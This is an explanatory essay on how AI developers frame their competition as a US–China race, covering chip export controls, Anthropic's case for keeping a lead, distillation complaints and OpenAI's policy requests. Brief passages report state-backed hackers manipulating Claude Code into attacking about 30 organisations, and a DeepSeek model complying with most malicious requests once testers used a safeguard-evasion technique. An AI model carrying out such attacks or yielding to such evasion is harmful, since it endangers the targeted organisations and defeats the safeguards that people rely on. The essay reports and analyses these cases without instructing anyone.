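# How AI developers describe their competition as a race between the United States and China

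## The two races and where developers write about them

A few companies, most of them American, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known of these frontier developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They compete with one another for customers, researchers and the chips their models run on, but their executives often describe the contest to governments as one with China.

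The company race is the competition among AI developers, mainly American ones, to build and sell more capable models first. The national race is the competition between the United States and China for advantage in AI. Either race could continue without the other. If China had no AI industry, OpenAI and Anthropic would still be trying to release the better model first and sign up the same corporate customers. The national race would go on even if one company bought every other American lab, which would largely end the company race. In practice the two overlap. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025, is a commercial rival to the American labs and also a standard example in arguments made in Washington about China.

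The term "China framing" covers any description of AI competition mainly as the national race, whether the writer is truly alarmed about the Chinese government, wants to win a subsidy, or has some other motive. Displacement is the stronger claim that this framing replaces analysis of the company race, so that officials stop asking how American developers' rivalry with one another affects their behavior. A text that covers both races can use the China framing without displacing that analysis.

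### Essays, submissions, testimony and advertisements

Developers write about the national race in several kinds of text, and it matters who the text is for and who chose the question. Much of the material below comes from *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Its writer co-authored a study of the subject and is openly critical of the race story. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which the article lists among the foundations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China.

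A chief executive's essay is the freest form. It has no set questions or page limit, and its readers include employees, investors and rivals as well as officials. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a group of allied democracies build up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. Such essays have room for doubts and qualifications, while company policy papers have less. Companies write those papers for legislative staff and agency officials who want proposals they can act on, and usually include a request with the China argument.

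Replies to government consultations are narrower still. In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for comments on its planned national AI policy, the AI Action Plan. Anthropic's reply called for testing models for national security risks and keeping strict controls on chip sales to China, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of those controls. OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, by Transformer's count. The administration had already made American dominance in AI its goal, and the finished plan opens with the statement that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". Any company that wanted something from the plan therefore had good reason to write in those terms, whatever its executives privately thought about their competitors.

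In congressional testimony, lawmakers describe the competition before witnesses do. On December 3, 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee to answer questions about chips reaching China. Before Huang spoke, the chairman, Tim Scott, declared "a global race to develop and scale artificial intelligence" and added that it was "not simply about market share" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A witness can dispute that description, but doing so uses up time and goodwill.

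Paid political advertising is aimed at voters and officials, and an advertisement can make only about one point. The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War." Other advertisements come from intermediaries whose names don't always reveal which company paid. Transformer describes Facebook and television advertisements about the race with China from the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds. It also describes Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The super PAC raised over $100 million, and one of its stated aims is to oppose policies that would help China gain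 superiority in AI.

### The national race as an idea, 2017 to 2021

Talk of an AI race predates ChatGPT. In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The same year Vladimir Putin said that whichever nation led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". By the time CNAS published *Killer Apps* in 2019, that view was common in the world's capitals. American defense circles noticed the Chinese plan at once. The contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS published a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* comparing the moment to the space race.

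People inside AI companies were already talking about a race between the two countries, and they drew opposite lessons from it. Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep pace, according to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) One of the officials later concluded that Altman's claim was a sales pitch. Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, warned the same year that a race between the two countries could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". The Cairo Review quotes this warning and contrasts it with Amodei's later support for winning such a race.

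In an early academic warning, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh observed that people were increasingly talking about AI as a race, and that the talk reflected something real. The paper's first lines mention both the company race and the national race, with industry research groups competing for a small pool of talented researchers and states such as China announcing ambitions for global leadership. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed the dangers of the race narrative alongside those of an actual race, which include cutting corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict. These dangers can arise separately, since a developer who wrongly believes a rival is close behind may skimp on testing, and a real race can have the same effect even if nobody calls it one. They also looked for other ways to describe the rush to build AI that would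 encourage collaboration.

Researchers received the warning well, and *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* shared the best paper award at the conference where it was presented. Ó hÉigeartaigh's slides for a later talk (2019, *AGI*) split the subject further, listing national strategies, the contest for research talent and business applications among the "races" then under way. Dividing the subject into two races is therefore a simplification, though a workable one.

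Mark Zuckerberg's Senate testimony in April 2018 is the usual example of a technology executive using the national race to argue against regulation. The hearing followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg told senators that American companies must be free to innovate in areas such as face recognition, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors and others around the world". Transformer interprets this as an early attempt to head off oversight. VentureBeat's report of the exchange complicates that interpretation a little. Zuckerberg was answering a question from Senator Orrin Hatch about which kinds of regulation would not help, and he also accepted that companies should obtain special consent for face recognition.

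In other exchanges that day, though, Senator Lindsey Graham asked Zuckerberg to name Facebook's biggest competitor, and Zuckerberg replied that it had many, Abramson (2018) reported in Fortune. Senator Dan Sullivan invited him to agree that only America could have produced such a company. Zuckerberg began to praise Chinese internet firms instead, and Sullivan, laughing, told him the right answer was yes. At least in 2018, some of the interest in a story about national superiority came from senators.

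The idea gained official standing in 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence reported that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." Congress had created the commission, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. Its report recommended more federal research money, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Transformer notes that industry insiders filled many of the commission's seats, and that it influenced the people who later carried out the policy.

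### What a lead is worth

A lead is the time, usually in months, by which one developer's or country's best models are ahead of another's. In most industries, a lead of a few months brings only a temporary benefit. The national race seems so urgent to some of its proponents because they think a lead in AI may become a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), though The Cairo Review points out that he was not writing about great-power competition. The concept is relevant to both races because, in principle, a company could hold such an advantage as well as a state could.

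After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the concept spread in Washington together with two others that Transformer identifies: "short timelines", the expectation that AGI is near, and "fast takeoffs", the expectation that it will arrive suddenly. If AGI is near, there is little time to catch up later; if it arrives suddenly, a small lead can become a very large one; and if that large lead brings lasting dominance, a lead of a few months now could decide the race permanently. Without all three assumptions, a lead is still valuable, but a rival could catch up. The size of the lead also determines how much room there is for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up.

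Leads depend heavily on compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. It comes from specialized chips that perform huge numbers of calculations at once. Only a few companies can make these chips, and the memory they need is also scarce, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains. Five large technology companies made more than $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expected that figure to grow by another 75% in 2026. A government that wants to influence who can build advanced AI can restrict chips much more easily than ideas or software, because chips are physical objects that come from few suppliers and that officials can count and stop at a border.

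Distillation is one way around a shortage of compute. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The new model gains some of the stronger one's abilities at a fraction of the original cost. Chip rules do not prevent this because it requires only access to the stronger model's answers, which is why American developers worry about Chinese firms distilling their products. American developers could also distill each other's models.

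### Export controls since 2022

Export controls, the main policy that the national race has produced, are US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A company that wants to export a controlled chip applies for a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. The outcome depends largely on the review policy. BIS nearly always refuses applications under a "presumption of denial", while "case-by-case review" means that officials weigh each one.

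The Biden administration imposed the first broad controls in October 2022. A year later BIS widened them to close loopholes, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Nvidia responded by designing a weaker chip for the Chinese market, the H20, which the Trump administration temporarily blocked in April 2025. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Industry and allied governments protested. BIS announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule.

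The largest loosening of chip export controls came in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 was far more powerful than the H20, though it was not Nvidia's best chip. Nvidia had argued for wider sales and Anthropic for tighter controls, and both cited the race with China in support.

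The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on January 15, moving the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Under its conditions, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen who uses them remotely. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and the exporter must certify that no American customer will wait longer as a result. That last condition shows how a policy can address the race with China without addressing the race among developers. It protects American buyers as a group, including frontier developers that are bidding against one another for the same chips.

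In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in its third quarter, but by mid-November it had stopped shipping them and had left them out of its forecast, according to a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

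Meanwhile, Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced Nvidia chips had found that they could rent time on them in data centers in, say, Malaysia. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that the chips never enter China, but their computing power is available there. BIS had required licenses since 2023 for sales to Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world, and it restated that requirement in May 2026, according to Quartz (2026). The requirement did not cover renting from a company with no Chinese owner.

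A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to end the practice. Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold, which works out to about 570 chips at the performance ceiling of the January rule. Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses too, with an exception for qualifying American companies. The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

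The administration was not united behind the rule. In an unusual admission, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this to mean that Commerce had resisted until the White House forced it to act. The rule is interim, and companies can comment on it until January 19, 2027. Data centers that were already serving Chinese firms above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a license.

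## The case that democracies must keep a lead over China

Among frontier developers, Anthropic has made the fullest case for export controls. Amodei set out the core of it in 2024 and has returned to it in three later essays and an interview, and the company has restated it in Senate testimony and a long policy paper. Anthropic argues that AI will probably outperform people at nearly everything within a few years, and that this will give whoever controls it great military and political power. It argues that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would use that power for repression, and that export controls can hold China back because its main shortage is advanced chips. It also argues that a large American lead would give developers time to be careful, which they would not have in a close race.

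The final step explains how a company can warn about the dangers of AI and still want its country to win a race to build it. Amodei still worries about the safety catastrophes he warned of in 2017, but he wants to reduce the risk by widening the democracies' lead over China.

### From an entente to a coalition

*Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about what AI could do for medicine, poverty and economic growth. Amodei expected AI to improve health almost by its nature, but he saw no strong reason to think it would also favor democracy or peace. If anything, he thought it was likely to improve propaganda and surveillance, which are autocrats' main tools.

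Amodei's "current guess" at a solution was an "entente strategy", a name he shared with a forthcoming paper from the research organization RAND. The coalition of democracies would build AI quickly and keep chips from its rivals. It would also use AI to achieve military superiority, which he called the stick. The carrot was an offer to share AI's benefits with more and more countries in return for their support. He compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. Eventually, even the coalition's worst adversaries would be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same terms. The most optimistic outcome was an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

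Four months earlier, in June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a more militant version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and expected automated AI researchers to develop far more capable systems soon afterward. He argued that a country with such systems could defeat any rival's military, perhaps even its nuclear deterrent. He complained that American labs guarded their secrets so poorly that they were in effect giving them to China, and predicted that the US government would end up running the work in a project like the Manhattan Project. Like Amodei, Aschenbrenner wanted a healthy lead partly because it would leave time for safety. But Amodei would leave development to regulated private companies and rely more on chip controls.

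By June 2026 the entente had become a more detailed proposal. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei described a coalition whose members would share chips freely with each other, deny them to adversaries, coordinate safety rules, and defend one another with AI. Every member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home. The coalition would start with democracies, but other countries could join if they met its standards, and ideally the whole world would.

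So far China has faced more restrictions than incentives to cooperate. In a February 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei suggested that American companies could rent their models to Chinese users for work on cancer drugs or energy while blocking questions about weapons. But in September 2025 Anthropic, which already barred access from China, also barred companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners have their headquarters there. The policy has a security rationale, since Chinese law can compel firms to share data with the intelligence services.

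### A country of geniuses in a data center

Amodei finds the term AGI imprecise and writes instead about "powerful AI". He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work by itself for days or weeks on anything a person could do at a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies at once, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

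In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away and would very likely arrive within the next few. His main evidence is the scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers give them more compute and training. He also notes that AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, which speeds up work on the next model, and he thought that in a year or two a model might be able to build its successor without help.

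Four months later, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) pointed to a more concrete sign. In April the company had given selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

The claim about power follows from the size of this imaginary country. Amodei suggests that ten million of its 100 million geniuses could work on military strategy, ten million on drone manufacturing, ten million on intelligence, and so on. A nation three years behind might be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The gap could also grow because each generation of AI helps to build the next, so a lead of months might become a decisive strategic advantage.

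An obvious objection is that nuclear weapons would still deter an attack by a country with better AI. In reply, Amodei suggests that powerful AI might locate nuclear submarines, hack the satellites that detect launches, or manipulate the people who operate the weapons. He also suggests that a country might use surveillance and propaganda to take over another so gradually that there was never a clear moment to retaliate. He grants that these things may not be feasible and says only that the stakes are too high to take the risk. That is a reason to take precautions, but it is a much weaker claim than a forecast that deterrence will fail.

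He also considers a balance of power inadequate. If several blocs had powerful AI and none could conquer the others, each could still repress its own population, and people without their own AI would have little chance of overthrowing their rulers.

### Why the Chinese Communist Party

Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and informers, some of whom refuse to carry out the worst orders. AI could remove that limit. Amodei imagines drones that follow every citizen, systems that read all electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, and propaganda that an AI tailors to one person over several years. Anthropic considers the nearest existing example to be Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications.

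Amodei ranks the CCP first among those who might misuse AI to seize power, because China has strong AI companies, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democratic governments come second, followed by undemocratic countries with large data centers and then by AI companies themselves, which he admits is awkward for a chief executive to write. His June 2026 essay proposes banning the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and stopping the government from buying Americans' data in bulk for surveillance. He therefore doesn't assume that the American government is safe with powerful AI, only that courts, elections and a free press make abuse easier to prevent there.

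Critics object that a government can repress its own citizens without threatening other countries, and they question whether Americans should fear China's government enough to race. Amodei himself writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by the CCP.

In January 2025, Amodei answered this only briefly in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, writing that China's government "has behaved aggressively on the world stage" and would be less restrained if it matched the United States in AI. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, gave a Senate subcommittee a fuller answer that December in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. He described China's economic strategy of becoming independent of foreign technology while making other countries dependent on Chinese products. He also described a campaign, discovered by Anthropic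 that September, in which hackers manipulated its coding tool, Claude Code, into attacking about 30 organizations around the world. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. The AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in only for the main decisions.

Anthropic later added that Chinese surveillance technology helps autocrats elsewhere and that China's military is already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It also argued that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the CCP could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone else had a comparable tool for defense.

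The hacking campaign is the best of this evidence because it shows someone using AI against targets abroad. But espionage is much less serious than conquest, and many governments practice it. Beijing's aims for AI are also in dispute. The stronger reply to the objection depends on capability more than intentions. If one government gains overwhelming power, every other country has to rely on its restraint, and Amodei would rather not rely on the CCP's. A country outside the coalition could reasonably feel the same about Washington, which may be why he wants membership to be open.

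### Chips as the bottleneck

China has plenty of most things that AI requires, except chips. Chhabra told the senators that it added more than 400 gigawatts of electricity generation in 2024, over ten times what the United States added. It also produces far more science and engineering graduates than the United States and has a manufacturing base more than twice as large. But the best American chip designs were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, by his account, and manufacturers were probably making a hundred times as many of them. China struggles to catch up because the most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which it cannot legally sell to China. Chhabra called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the CCP close the gap.

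DeepSeek's R1 seemed to undermine this argument in January 2025. If a Chinese company could nearly match American models at a fraction of the cost, perhaps chips mattered less than people had assumed. Amodei replied within days, using made-up but plausible numbers. In his example, a model that costs $1 million to train can solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If a new technique makes training twice as efficient, a developer can reach 40% for $5 million, but smarter models are so valuable that it will spend the full $10 million anyway and get a better one. By this reasoning, cheaper training makes a large stock of chips more useful and doesn't reduce demand for them.

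He estimated that such improvements were cutting the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold each year. DeepSeek's base model, V3, fitted that trend, coming close to American models seven to ten months older at a lower cost, though not an astonishingly low one. It was historic because a Chinese company was the first to reach that lower cost.

Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, worth around $1 billion. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, but $10 billion is hard to hide and $100 billion is harder. If export controls kept China from getting millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. If the controls failed, both sides would have it. Amodei feared that China might then pull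 ahead, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a larger industrial base.

### Would controls speed up China's own chip industry?

In the interview, Schneider raised Nvidia's objection that every chip American companies don't sell in China creates demand for Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and so helps a competitor grow. Amodei agreed that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years. But he expected the important period to be 2026 and 2027, or 2030 at the latest, and said policy should target those years. He called a Chinese chip industry that matures in the late 2030s "almost irrelevant" on that timescale.

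Anthropic doubts that controls are speeding up China's progress. Beijing started its big chip programs, including Made in China 2025 and a national investment fund, years before the controls, so it evidently didn't need them as a motive. Even with that money, Chinese chipmakers haven't closed the gap. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans that put the total computing power of Huawei's 2026 output at 4% of Nvidia's, and expected 2% in 2027. Anthropic also doubts that scarcity will force Chinese labs to invent better methods, because discovering those methods takes many experiments, which also need compute.

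Amodei's reply works only if powerful AI arrives soon, so anyone who expects it in 2040 has more reason to take Nvidia's objection seriously. The other reply doesn't depend on the date, but it is harder to prove, because nobody can observe how fast Huawei would have grown without controls and the figures for 2026 and 2027 come from companies' plans. Those figures are good evidence that China won't replace American chips in the next year or two, but much weaker evidence about the following decade.

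### The distillation complaint

In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that the United States led China by "at least several months", a small lead given the American advantage in compute. It says Chinese labs have stayed close by getting around the controls in two ways.

Chinese companies have had access to chips that they aren't supposed to have. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Amodei had thought that smugglers could hide $1 billion but not $10 billion. Chinese companies also rented chips in Southeast Asia, which was legal until the November 2026 rule.

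The other route is distillation, and two American developers complained about it publicly in February 2026. On February 12 OpenAI sent a memo to the House select committee on China accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from American models and had disguised where their requests came from. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report appeared in The News.

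Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Since Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, the labs used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers.

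The requests focused on what Claude did best, such as writing code and using software tools. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which makes good training material, and to grade other answers. It also asked for politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic detected MiniMax's operation while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

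Distillation is legitimate in itself, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, placed Anthropic's accusation in a long debate over where standard industry practice ends and fraud begins. Anthropic objects to competitors who distill its models by using fake accounts and breaking its terms of service. Even this may not be clearly illegal, since the company later asked Congress to clarify that it is. Google and xAI have made similar accusations against Chinese companies, according to Mahmood, who submitted written testimony to the House committee.

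Anthropic thinks the complaint strengthens the case for chip controls in two ways. If Chinese labs made some of their rapid progress by copying, that progress is weaker evidence that the controls have failed. Copying also requires chips, because a lab has to train its own model on the answers it collects. Just Security similarly concluded that DeepSeek's efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone".

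However, the complaints don't show how much the copying helped. Anthropic counted exchanges but didn't measure how much they improved anyone's model. DeepSeek, the company that started the argument about chips, accounts for only about 1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted. A year earlier, Amodei had also credited DeepSeek's V3 to "genuine and impressive innovations", while taking no position on reports of distillation. The MiniMax case does show that when a better American model goes on public sale, competitors can learn more from it. If the American lead depends on chip controls alone, competitors will keep gaining capabilities this way.

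### What a lead is supposed to buy

The physicist Max Tegmark called the entente strategy "fundamentally flawed" and against American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. This objection is harder to answer than a complaint about fairness to China, because Amodei believes that AI systems could themselves become dangerous to humanity. An AI that escapes human control would be no safer if it were built in the United States.

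He answered that a lead makes caution possible. He told Schneider that if the two countries were evenly matched, nothing would stop either from pushing ahead, because the technology has so much economic and military value and each would worry about being dominated by the other. But if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front. He didn't think a lead of more than two years was feasible, and even two would require much better protection against theft of the models.

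A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up leaves less time for safety work. Amodei favors export controls mainly because they slow the rival without reducing that time. He admitted that the plan might prove futile, but he thought it was the best one available.

He considered agreement with Beijing much less promising. Congress can make OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all follow the same law, but no authority can bind both the United States and China. Treaties might make things "10% safer", and he wanted to take that 10%. He thought only very strong evidence that AI threatened every country would persuade two rival powers to stop, and he told people who want a pause to go and find that evidence.

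Anthropic adds that a close race would probably make companies in both countries release models sooner and with less testing, and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also thinks Chinese labs are less careful. Only three of the top 13 had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

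This part of the argument explains why someone worried about safety might support the controls, but it requires two things that the controls don't provide. First, the lead has to be long enough. Six months of extra care would use up most or all of a lead of "several months", so the United States has yet to reach the position the plan describes. Second, American companies have to spend the time on safety instead of on beating each other, and the *2028* paper says little about their rivalry. Amodei would manage that competition through industry standards and regulation, but by his own account, American policymakers had largely rejected even modest proposals. In June 2026 he went further and called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for the government to have the power to block their release.

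### Two scenarios for 2028

The *2028* paper presents the argument as a choice for policymakers. Anthropic writes that calling the competition a race can wrongly suggest a finish line. It expects a continuing contest over who builds the best models, who puts them to use at home, who sells them abroad and who stays politically stable through the economic upheaval. In its view, model quality matters most, but China could make up for slightly worse models by adopting them faster or selling them more cheaply.

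In the first scenario, the United States has closed the loopholes by 2028. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing, so China can't match an American lab's latest leap in ability until 2029 or 2030. American AI runs much of the world economy. The lead attracts allies and talented researchers, deters aggression, and gives the US government leverage to seek China's cooperation on AI safety and trade.

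In the second scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing has moved faster to use AI throughout its economy and military. Its hackers have gained more access to critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centers around the world, particularly in poorer countries, and offer second-best but cheap models. China can spare its own chips for these data centers because it uses American ones at home.

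The lead of 12 to 24 months is a hope, and it depends on new policy. So does the paper's most striking figure on compute. One study estimated that the United States would have about 11 times as much as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. (The 4% figure for Huawei compares two companies' output in one year, so it doesn't measure the same thing.)

Amodei's 2025 estimate offers a rough check on whether the two figures are consistent. If the cost of a given level of ability falls fourfold each year, a developer with one eleventh of the compute will reach that level about 21 months late. If costs fall tenfold each year, the delay is about a year. This assumes that new techniques reach both countries at the same time and that neither side's supply of chips grows. Distillation would shorten the delay, and secrecy about methods at American labs would lengthen it. Still, the claimed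 lead is about what an elevenfold advantage should produce.

To reach the first scenario, Anthropic makes three requests:

- Stop chip smuggling, restrict Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.
- Deter distillation, clarify that it is illegal when done this way, and make it easier for American labs to share information about it with each other and the government.
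- Promote exports of American AI, so that other countries build on it before China can offer them a cheaper alternative.

Washington's record on these is mixed. On chips, Chhabra urged senators on December 2, 2025 to keep the H200 and similar products out of China, but President Trump approved H200 sales later that month. The November 2026 rule on remote access gave Anthropic much of what it wanted on foreign data centers. On distillation, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill, and a White House memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, singled out China, as ASIS International reported.

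The third request matches what the administration already wanted, but it is harder to reconcile with Amodei's own writing. In January 2026 he mocked the argument that selling chips to China helps America win by spreading its technology "around the world". He compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. The paper avoids a contradiction because it supports selling American AI around the world but keeping advanced chips from China. But in June, a month after the paper appeared, Amodei complained that governments were still treating AI as an instrument of trade policy when they should treat it more like nuclear weapons.

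## The race as a case for lighter regulation, public support and wider exports

Much of the American technology industry wants Washington to treat AI as a matter of trade and industrial policy. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have argued, in different ways, that the United States could lose to China if it regulates its developers too heavily, builds power plants too slowly or makes American products too hard for other countries to buy.

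The best version of this argument begins with the fact that a state law on AI raises costs mainly for the companies that the state can reach. Anyone can download a DeepSeek model for free, and California can do little about how a lab in Hangzhou trained it. If the law makes American models arrive later or cost more, a bank in Indonesia may choose the Chinese one. Once the bank has built its systems around that model, switching is expensive, and its suppliers have a reason to use compatible technology. At a hearing in May 2025, recorded in Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, warned of "another Huawei", in which the United States would again fall behind and then have to ask other countries to tear out Chinese equipment.

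Unlike Amodei's case for chip controls, the arguments for lighter regulation, public support and wider exports don't depend on AGI being near, because a company can lose a market to a Chinese rival however fast the technology improves. The stakes are also lower, since a company can usually compete again for a market it has lost, while a country can't catch up with a rival that has a decisive strategic advantage.

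### Altman's article of 2024

Sam Altman made an early version of this case in *The Washington Post* in July 2024. He argued that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI would spy on their own citizens, build cyberweapons and make companies hand over user data, and that only a coalition led by the United States could prevent this. He told Axios (2024) that officials weren't taking the matter seriously enough.

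In the article, Altman called for government and industry to work together to protect data centers and model weights from hackers. He wanted far more data centers and power plants, arguing that early investment in broadband cables had kept the United States at the center of the digital revolution for decades. He also asked for clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and for new international institutions, perhaps modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or on ICANN, the body that standardizes internet addresses.

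GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* called the argument familiar but the proposals more detailed than before, and detected an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. Still, the fourth request was for a kind of oversight. By the following March, OpenAI had proposed a "Compact for AI" among American allies, which would ease access to capital and supply chains and set common standards for protecting data centers.

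### OpenAI's five requests

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in the company's submission on the AI Action Plan that the CCP was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. He considered DeepSeek's R1 at best equal to several American models, but thought it showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. He listed four advantages for China: it can marshal resources quickly, it can spread its AI through the Belt and Road Initiative, its program of building infrastructure abroad, it benefits from American state laws on AI, and it benefits from copyright rules in democracies that restrict or fail to protect the use of published work in training. The last two items concern laws that OpenAI wanted to change or prevent.

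State legislators introduced 781 AI bills in the first weeks of 2025. OpenAI asked for federal preemption, under which federal law would override state law. Under its proposal, companies that volunteered to share information with the government and work with it on testing would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane argued that states can enforce such laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. This is plausible, but its importance depends on the cost of compliance, for which he gave no figure.

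OpenAI wanted the government to defend the view that training AI on copyrighted work is "fair use", a doctrine under which American courts allow some unlicensed copying. Lehane assumed that Chinese developers would train on copyrighted books and articles whatever American law required. If American companies could not, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over".

Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* called it absurd to suggest that America would immediately lose if its companies had to pay for data. (Platformer's writer co-hosts a podcast at *The New York Times*, which is suing OpenAI, and has a partner who works at Anthropic.) More than 400 Hollywood figures told the administration that AI companies could simply negotiate licenses. They have a point, because American companies would still have data without fair use, although it would be more expensive and some of it would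 be unavailable. The China argument still has some force, because a cost that only one side has to pay matters more in a close contest, and a small American startup would find it harder to bear than OpenAI would.

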